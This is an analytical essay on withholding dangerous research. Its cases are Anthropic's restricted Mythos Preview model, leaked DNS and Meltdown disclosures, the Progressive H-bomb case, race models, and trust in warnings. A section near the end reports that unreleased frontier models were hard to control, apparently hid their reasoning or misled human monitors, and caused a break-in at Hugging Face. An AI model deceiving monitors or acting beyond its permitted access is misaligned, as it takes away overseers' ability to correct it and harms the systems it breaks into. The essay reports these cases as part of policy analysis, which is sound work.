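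Marcus's pattern doesn't settle Anthropic's motives either, since a sincere company that needed time to build safeguards would also warn, wait and release. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class, so the June release wasn't a reversal, though it came sooner than many people expected. The pattern is also rarer than he suggests. According to The Decoder, the industry's usual practice between GPT-2 and Mythos Preview was to test a model, add safeguards and release it.

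Some of what Anthropic did both protected software and promoted its products. In its May update, it wrote that Project Glasswing had prompted many organisations to search their own code with models anyone could buy. It had also launched a security product for business customers, who used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, not Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's reports, largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. If the alarm over Mythos Preview brought in some of those customers, it made their software safer and earned Anthropic money.

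## Does withholding slow rivals down or draw them in?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models were almost equally good at breaking into computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated another company would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model. Either the announcement helped or provoked OpenAI, or OpenAI was already close to having such a model.

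A refusal to publish can draw rivals in. They may use it as a clue to reconstruct what was withheld, or become interested in an idea they had overlooked. They may also learn that they are behind and hurry, perhaps taking less care.

### Reconstructing what is missing

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in it that let an attacker plant false addresses, so someone who typed a bank's name might reach an impostor's site. Software makers began preparing a fix in secret that March and released it together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced the flaw the same day but withheld the details, which he planned to present at a conference 30 days later.

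He also asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw, but they largely ignored the request (Edge 2008). The secret lasted 13 days, according to CircleID's *Day 30*.

The guess that mattered came from Halvar Flake, a security researcher who had been reading a basic text on DNS in his spare time. According to techpartner.news, he wrote that he had done "pretty much no protocol work in my life" and had little hope of being right. The security firm Matasano, which had learned the details from Kaminsky, then posted a confirmation. It soon removed the post and apologised, but people had already copied it. techpartner.news called Flake's guess "right on", but natron (2008), writing to a security mailing list that day in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, called it close but incomplete and thought Matasano had filled in the rest.

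Flake also had a good clue in the patch. A DNS server accepts an answer only if it carries the right identification number, which an attacker had one chance in 65,536 of guessing. Patched servers also varied a second number, which cut the chance to about one in a billion. Anyone who compared the old and new software could see that the attack involved forging answers, and only had to work out why guessing had become so easy.

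The secret had lasted more than three months before 8 July, even though the people coordinating the patch had contacted about 150 software makers. The announcement and the patch came out together, so nobody can tell which did more to cause the leak 13 days later. But the delay gave people time to install the patch. Metzger (2008), writing to a cryptography mailing list the day after the leak, wasn't surprised by it and was glad of "a couple extra weeks to patch". If Kaminsky had published everything on 8 July, attackers would have had the method before most people had installed the patch.

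Outsiders detected the Meltdown flaw before any announcement. Meltdown affected Intel processors and let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. The companies involved kept it secret for seven months and planned to reveal it on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, so their fix, Page Table Isolation, appeared on an open mailing list. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who thought the change had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure".

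News of the flaw broke early because people analysed those patches, according to bit-tech's *Intel confirms Meltdown while Spectre hits everyone* (2018). Flashpoint, a security company, dates the full disclosure to 3 January, six days earlier than planned. All About Circuits reported that many engineers were still testing their own fixes because they thought they had until the 9th. Like Flerov when fission papers vanished from American journals, the observers succeeded because they knew what normal activity looked like, and they could see that the patching was too hurried.

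#### A lawsuit as confirmation

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, sent the Department of Energy a draft article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the managing editor asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The government instead sued to stop publication and won an injunction, which American courts have hardly ever granted against a news story, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

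The suit largely answered the editor's question. Morland had worked from interviews and unclassified documents, so he couldn't be certain that he had put the pieces together correctly, but the government would have had little reason to fight an article that was nonsense. Still, the suit was only rough confirmation, not proof of every detail. FAS's *Secrecy & Government Bulletin* (1999) describes the article as broadly conceptual and notes that it contained some errors.

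Most of the facts Morland used were already public, so his main contribution was to select the right ones. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes an affidavit from an editor of the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, who swore that a person with "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" could deduce the basic principles from public information. The Harvard Crimson's *At Last* listed public libraries, scientific journals and the *Encyclopedia Americana* among the places where the supposed secrets had appeared. The government gave up after six months, when another publication printed the same information, and *The Progressive* ran the article unaltered in November.

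The case left the public with an exaggerated idea of what the magazine had printed. Morland later wrote that most people who remember the case but never read the article think he published instructions for building a hydrogen bomb in a suburban garage, "a quite impossible task". Nobody has identified a country that built a bomb sooner because of it.

### When a warning supplies the idea

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book he was reading on chemical and biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy, quotes him as writing that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing concern again and again.

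This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because al-Zawahiri was privately telling a colleague about the effect on himself. But al-Qaeda's leaders had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years and considered it a duty to get them, so the warnings may have influenced which weapons they pursued more than whether they pursued any. The Americans were also talking openly about a danger rather than withholding specific research, so the closest parallel is a laboratory that publicly explains why it won't publish.

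Al-Zawahiri and Atif started their programme the following month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The programme experimented with several biological agents, according to the Jamestown Foundation, but al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. In 2001 bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, though neither of those programmes was advanced enough to provide one. An American air strike killed Atif that November and the war drove al-Qaeda from its Afghan bases, so the biological programme had only about two and a half years to produce anything.

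The American warnings drew in a new group, but it had very little money or expertise. The people who discussed misusing GPT-2 on internet forums in 2019 also had very little of either.

### Do rivals race harder when they know who is ahead?

Laboratories that are competing to develop a technology already know it is interesting, but they may react to news about who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

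Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who builds AI first more than safety does.

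Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the *n* teams know. In each case below, safety can't exceed 1.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
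- If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
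| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When the teams are as hostile to each other as possible, public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge, and much more dangerous when skill matters most. With private knowledge, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile, public knowledge is safer.

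In this model, an extra competitor can do more harm than extra information. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, making private capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%, while adding a third team and keeping capabilities private raises it to 50%. So a dramatic refusal to publish might do most of its damage by attracting a new competitor. This doesn't hold when skill matters far more than risk-taking, because extra teams then make a weak winner less likely.

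#### When a small lead isn't decisive

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model two states compete, and the chance that the first one wins is

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

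In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when *m*, which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, is above about 6. Below that, a state gains too little from a small lead to sacrifice safety for it, and a state that learns it is far behind competes less. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues about too much information therefore applies to races in which even a slight lead almost guarantees victory. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when progress is predictable, for example when a new technology is a version of an existing one.

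In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give way. The Soviet Union offered no proof, but the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and instead of giving way the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

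South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and no rival started a programme in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. Few of South Africa's neighbours could have joined a nuclear race anyway. Secrecy can also make states race when they have no real competitor. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

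Real people may not give up as readily as the states in these models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player technology race and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. If that holds outside the laboratory, announcing a big lead may make competitors less careful even when they have little hope of winning.

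If an AI company describes a model without releasing it, rivals may believe the company is ahead but be unable to measure the gap, as Khrushchev's rivals were. Anthropic was in that position only briefly. It published test scores and let AISI run its own tests, so competitors knew fairly well how far ahead Anthropic was.

### What competitors did after Mythos Preview

Competitors could have begun responding about two weeks before the model's official announcement. In late March 2026 a misconfigured website exposed a draft post in which Anthropic described the model as "a step change", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

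| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts a scheme giving vetted security workers more access to its models |
| Late March | Draft post about Mythos Preview leaks |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 7 May | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
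| 7 July | Reuters reports that China may restrict foreign access to its best models |
| 21 July | Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, because a company can't design, train and test a leading model in a month. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) already described the model, code-named Spud, as upcoming.

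In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The gaps between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are too small to show which company was ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a wider lead for the newer version of Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5, which later scored three in ten.

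OpenAI could have changed its access rules much faster than it could train a model, but it had begun changing them in February too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced identity checks for security work, an invitation-only programme for people who needed fewer restrictions, and $10 million in credits for defenders. OpenAI argued that many companies would soon offer models with cybersecurity skills, some free to download, so defenders should get the best tools first. Anthropic gave much the same reason two months later.

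OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused fewer security requests, a week after Anthropic's announcement. It also planned to extend its access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes this as preparation for more capable models in the next few months. The post never mentions Anthropic, but it objects to the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which is easy to read as a criticism of Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* says the timing cannot be understood without Glasswing.

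OpenAI had probably already planned the product, but Anthropic's announcement may have affected its timing, its size or how OpenAI described it. Reporters were quick to see the product as imitation. Axios first wrote that OpenAI would restrict its new model, Spud, as Anthropic had restricted its own, then issued a correction because the restricted product was separate from Spud.

The two companies then competed over how many people they could give access to. Anthropic had given access to a few dozen organisations. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a rival model. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who described that model as roughly on a par with Mythos. By late June, OpenAI had made it more capable and more permissive. This kind of competition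 can weaken a restriction even if no one trains a more dangerous model, though it also gets the tools to more defenders.

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, stressed that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The public version had strict guardrails that an attacker would have had to get around first. Even so, defenders' head start over everyone else was shrinking within three weeks.

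#### Google

Google's restricted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, arrived three and a half months after Mythos Preview, which is long enough to adapt an existing model. It was a specialised version of a small, cheap model. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a system calling it up to five times for each report competed with much larger models on CyberGym. Tolomia (2026), in *Google is launching three new AI models*, noted that it works inside CodeMender, which Google had unveiled in October 2025 as a tool for finding and repairing flaws. Google was therefore working on the problem six months before Anthropic's announcement.

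*Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google limited the model to governments and trusted partners because of "the dual-use nature of this technology". Anthropic's example may have encouraged this caution, but Google could equally have followed OpenAI's February scheme or decided independently. Google gave a reason based on its own model, unlike most of the laboratories that followed OpenAI's lead in 2019, so its decision is somewhat better evidence of danger than theirs.

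#### Chinese developers

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early Chinese reactions, found few observers who openly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China worried more that Chinese companies were being shut out. No Chinese company belonged to Project Glasswing, so Chinese security firms couldn't use the model or see which flaws it had found, even though Chinese banks, power companies and government offices used much of the same software. The analysts concluded that the security firms would have to develop the technology themselves. Exclusion gave these firms a defensive reason to build a model like Mythos.

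Withholding also made such a model harder to build. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, pointed out that laboratories that are behind can't distil a model they can't use, because distilling means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. It added that it would become difficult even to find out how the leading models solved problems.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model to match Mythos before the end of the year. His forecast shows that Mythos had become a target, but Chinese laboratories had been trying to catch up with the leading American models since long before April. Others doubted that they would succeed so soon. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked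 the most advanced chips and enough data.

Chinese companies did not copy Anthropic's caution at first. By mid-July, Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 and another company had released Kimi K3, both free for anyone to download. Neither seems to have received close official scrutiny, but neither was as capable as Mythos, so their release doesn't show what a Chinese company would do with a model that capable. Three of four ChinaTalk staff writers thought the most likely outcome, or one tied for most likely, was a limited release to ministries and trusted companies, while the fourth expected the government to keep such a model secret.

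#### Governments

The US government mostly responded by trying to control who had the model. Late in April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give more organisations access. President Trump had repealed his predecessor's rules on AI, but by May his administration had changed its approach to vetting the most powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) found that officials and their allies were sending mixed signals about the change. By July, ChinaTalk was quoting a description of the outcome as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and attributed it to Mythos.

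The White House was probably reacting to the model's capabilities at least as much as to Anthropic's decision to withhold it. There were reasons for concern that spring besides Anthropic's announcement. AISI had tested the model and confirmed what it could do, and the same Fortune article quoted the security analyst John Hultquist as saying that the era of AI-driven exploitation was "already here".

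Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials were also considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. President Xi Jinping spoke that month about preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, but he also praised openness. If Beijing restricts its best models, foreign attackers will find them harder to get, but Chinese laboratories can continue developing them.

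### What a rival needs before a hint helps

An existence proof should draw in laboratories that had thought success too unlikely to justify the cost. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded. A laboratory that sees a 30% chance of success expects to get back $30 million, so it doesn't start. Then a competitor announces that it has succeeded. If the laboratory now thinks its own chance is 80%, it expects to get back $80 million and goes ahead.

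Hints matter most to groups that have the means to try but had doubted it was worth it. The announcement doesn't affect a laboratory that already thought its chance of success was 60%, which had already started, or a group with only $5 million, which can't afford to try.

OpenAI and Google had already started, which is why there is little sign that Mythos Preview changed what they built. Al-Qaeda couldn't afford to do much with its new interest. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 had the means to act on theirs, but only because Google gave them the computing power. A student who wanted to rebuild Mythos Preview would need far more computing power than anyone gives away.

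Some hints take far more resources to use than others. Flake needed a general knowledge of computer security, a textbook and some free time. A government that learned something from Morland's article would still have needed a working fission bomb, which a hydrogen bomb uses as its trigger, and the industry to produce the fuel. An AI laboratory is mainly limited by its chips, data and experienced staff, and it gains none of these by learning that a competitor has succeeded.

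A hint may also leave out the detail that a rival lacks. Soviet physicists learned from missing papers that the Americans had a secret project, but German physicists never learned that their own measurement of carbon was wrong. Anthropic published what Mythos Preview could do but said little about how it had trained the model. A competitor could infer that such hacking skill was possible and that it had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from special training in hacking. That was useful, but every leading laboratory was already trying to improve both.

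Attackers need much less to find flaws than to build a model. A skilled person can partly make up for a weaker model by guiding it, as Aisle did in its tests of small models. Aisle's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, told Axios in April that restricting a model made more sense if the worry was new exploits rather than bug finding. News that Mythos Preview had found thousands of bugs gave skilled attackers a reason to search harder with the tools they already had.

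## Does secrecy for safety's sake cost trust?

A rival laboratory can check a warning by trying to reproduce the withheld work, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust whoever gave it.

People can trust a warning, the body that issues it, or the research field as a whole. Trusting the warning means believing that the virus or model is dangerous. Trusting the body, such as a company or a health agency, means believing that it is honest and competent. Someone might believe that Mythos Preview was dangerous, doubt that Anthropic should decide who gets it, and still trust computer science as much as before.

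Nobody appears to have measured how withholding research for safety affects these kinds of trust. The nearest evidence comes from vaccines and tornado warnings, where experts also had to decide how much to tell people and how often to alarm them.

### Vague reassurance about vaccines

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good features or its drawbacks. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, lowered their trust, and led more of them to endorse conspiracy theories.

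Petersen explained the result in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Vague messages make people suspect that someone is misleading them, while officials can still address the concerns of people who hesitate because of a drawback they know about.

A British trial in April 2021 supports the same conclusion. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, adults rated either a message that tried to persuade them to get a COVID vaccine or one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. The balanced message seemed no less trustworthy overall, and slightly more so to people whose view of the vaccine was neutral or negative.

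These results apply only partly to withheld research. The vague vaccine messages played down a danger, whereas a company that withholds a model for safety draws attention to one. Health officials could also list every side effect without helping anyone do harm. Still, the experiments suggest that a laboratory will lose trust if it is vague about what it could safely explain.

Distrust can also spread to a whole field. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that messages from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of the 265, or one in five of everyone surveyed, felt that key information was missing. But all of these people were already hesitant, and people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

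### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives just by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit.

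Casualty figures don't show who ignored a warning, but surveys give some evidence. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done, within a month of the event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. Yet 65% of those surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the forecasters.

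Other studies find no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they had acted on a warning. People guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the average for their counties was about 87%. After a false alarm they felt much more relief and gratitude than during a warning, and no more anger. While 58% expected to be more likely to follow later warnings, 38% expected to second-guess them.

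That last result shouldn't comfort forecasters much, because what people expect to do is weaker evidence than what they did. But Trainor and colleagues note that much of the earlier research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, found no effect either. False alarms probably make some people slower to act, without destroying trust as quickly as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

People may be forgiving because they don't count every warning that doesn't come true as a mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, many people distinguished warnings that forecasters had good reason to give from warnings that were wrong. People who trusted their local weather providers also thought false alarms were rarer.

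Tornado forecasters have an advantage over AI laboratories because residents can judge them by their past warnings. The counties in the southeastern surveys had averaged about 12 or 13 warnings each in five years. Few AI companies have issued that many warnings about withheld models, so one that looks foolish could do more to damage trust.

### A false alarm or a risk avoided?

Withholding research can prevent the harm researchers feared, so if a year passes without that harm, it is hard to tell whether the fear was justified. A tornado warning is easier to check afterwards because it doesn't affect whether a tornado comes.

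Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is 50% likely to be dangerous. A dangerous model has a 90% chance of causing visible harm within a year if the company releases it, and a 10% chance if the company withholds it. A safe model causes no harm in either case.

If the company withholds the model and nothing happens for a year, the outsider should still think it 47% likely to be dangerous:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

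If the company had released the model, the same year without harm would have cut the probability to 9%. People can learn less from the absence of harm when a precaution is more effective.

Tests can sometimes show whether a warning was a false alarm. The warning about the botulinum toxin was one, at least regarding antitoxins, because another laboratory showed that an existing antitoxin worked against it. GPT-2 is harder to classify. No disaster followed its full release, but OpenAI had been open about its doubts, so its warning could count as justified by the standard many people apply to tornado warnings, even if the danger was small.

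Most outsiders never see such tests, so they have to rely on what they already thought of the laboratory. This helps explain why some people saw hype and others saw responsible caution in the same facts about Mythos Preview.

### When secrecy hid the danger

Secrecy around the bird flu papers helped people go on believing, wrongly, that a virus had killed certain ferrets. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear tests in the 1950s, kept secrets that made a danger look smaller than it was.

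On 1 March 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Ten days later the commission announced that some radioactivity had reached 236 islanders but that nobody had burns and all were well. Many of them soon developed burns and lost hair. The commission waited until February 1955 to publish a general account of how far fallout could spread.

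A 1955 Atomic Energy Commission booklet told people near the Nevada test site, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." Meanwhile, the commission was privately telling Kodak and other manufacturers where to expect fallout so they could protect their film. It gave no such warning to families who drank local milk, which could contain radioactive iodine. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered $50,000 each to people living downwind who had developed certain cancers.

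The commission had a real reason for some of this secrecy, because fallout contains clues to a bomb's design. But it could have advised families about milk without revealing those clues.

Hiding a danger should damage trust in an institution more than exaggerating one. The public may be relieved to learn that researchers exaggerated a danger, as people are after a false tornado alarm, but some people may already be ill by the time they learn that officials hid one. Exaggeration can still do harm, such as frightening people away from useful research.

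### Who was inside Project Glasswing?

Anthropic also told some organisations more than others. All the launch partners it announced were American. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic had named only 12 of about 40 organisations with access. Two sources said that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos, although the military was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

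Two days later, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the US agency that helps banks and power plants defend themselves didn't have the model. That looked odd for a programme intended for defence, though the agencies may have moved at different speeds. CISA had full access by June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House still hadn't given the agency clear guidance on how to use the model.

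Britain had more access to Claude Mythos than the rest of Europe. Its AI Security Institute tested the model early, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in mid-April that British banks would soon get it. Authorities elsewhere in Europe had almost no access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

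European bankers complained openly. In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions". Becker reported that Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, told Reuters that EU authorities should ask either Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. Startmag quoted Elderson, a European Central Bank official, who accepted that euro area banks didn't have the model but told them this was "no excuse for inertia".

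These officials wanted the model because they believed the warning that it was dangerous. Unequal access can therefore strengthen belief in a warning while weakening trust in the company that decides who gets protection. It also gives competitors an opportunity. OpenAI, for example, offered European banks GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a close replacement for Mythos.

Excluded researchers had a different complaint, that they couldn't check the company's claims. Khlaaf raised it about Mythos Preview, and the EFF raised it about GPT-2. If only partners can test a model, outsiders have to trust both the company and the partners it chose.

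Anthropic had a reason to keep the group small, since each new member adds to the risk of the model leaking. If each organisation independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the model each year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200.

On 2 June the company accepted that risk and added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. They included the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to CPO Magazine. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the enlarged programme would have reached one in a thousand of them.

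Access also came to depend on the US government. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, vetted security teams could apply for a newer Mythos model, but the directive still gave a European bank reason to doubt that access would last, however much it trusted Anthropic.

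### Stronger models that stay inside

By November 2026 the best models were available only inside the companies that made them. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had apparently hidden their reasoning or misled human monitors about it.

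Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and those who knew the models best feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and pointed out that the company had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

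The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how representative they were, but public evidence supports some of the story. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face. Together, these events are evidence that the hidden models are capable and can do harm without being released. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had also written publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

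Employees who accuse their executives of choosing profit over safety are unlikely to be trying to promote the company, though a story about secret, uncontrollable models could still make it look impressive.

This secrecy is harder to judge than in the earlier AI cases. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves described the dangers of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, and critics accused them of exaggerating. In November the most specific warnings came from employees who thought their companies weren't taking the danger seriously enough. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, these companies run the experiments and also decide how much people hear about the risks.

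### What the polls can't explain

No poll from 2026 appears to have asked whether people believe AI companies' warnings about models they withhold. The closest is Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which asked Americans about Elon Musk's warnings that AI is dangerous. The warnings made an impression on many, but a majority didn't trust Musk, who runs an AI company, to manage the risk. The survey ended on 3 April (Slingshot Strategies, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, 2026), four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't show how people reacted to the decision to withhold it.

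Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Secrecy may have contributed to the fall, but worries about jobs or bad experiences with chatbots may have too. The question also covered every business that uses AI, including banks and shops that have never withheld a model.

Trust was already low before Mythos Preview. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. People interviewed by YouGov wanted AI to earn their trust through proof rather than hype, but a company can't easily offer proof if it won't release the model. To find out whether secrecy itself lowers trust, pollsters would have to ask similar groups the same questions just before and just after a company withheld a model, with separate questions about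 the warning, the company and AI research.

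## How can dangerous details be withheld without misleading people?

A company that won't release a model can still give outsiders reasons to believe its warning, and can discourage them from inferring more than it has said. Governments faced a similar problem long before AI, and one early answer was to publish an official account that left out the dangerous parts.

### Explaining what is missing

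On 12 August 1945, three days after bombing Nagasaki, the United States released an official history of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the secret laboratories and factories and the basic physics of the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American war research, had expected the world to demand an explanation and wanted the official version to come out first, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* recounts.

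In an article for the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Smyth later wrote that many kinds of information can clearly be classed as secret or open, but that wartime knowledge that might be useful in peace was harder to classify. The project's security editors settled many of the hard cases by asking how long the information would stay secret. They let Smyth include facts that competent scientists already knew or could deduce, and facts that about 15 people in a good college laboratory could discover within a year. They kept out the bomb's design and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

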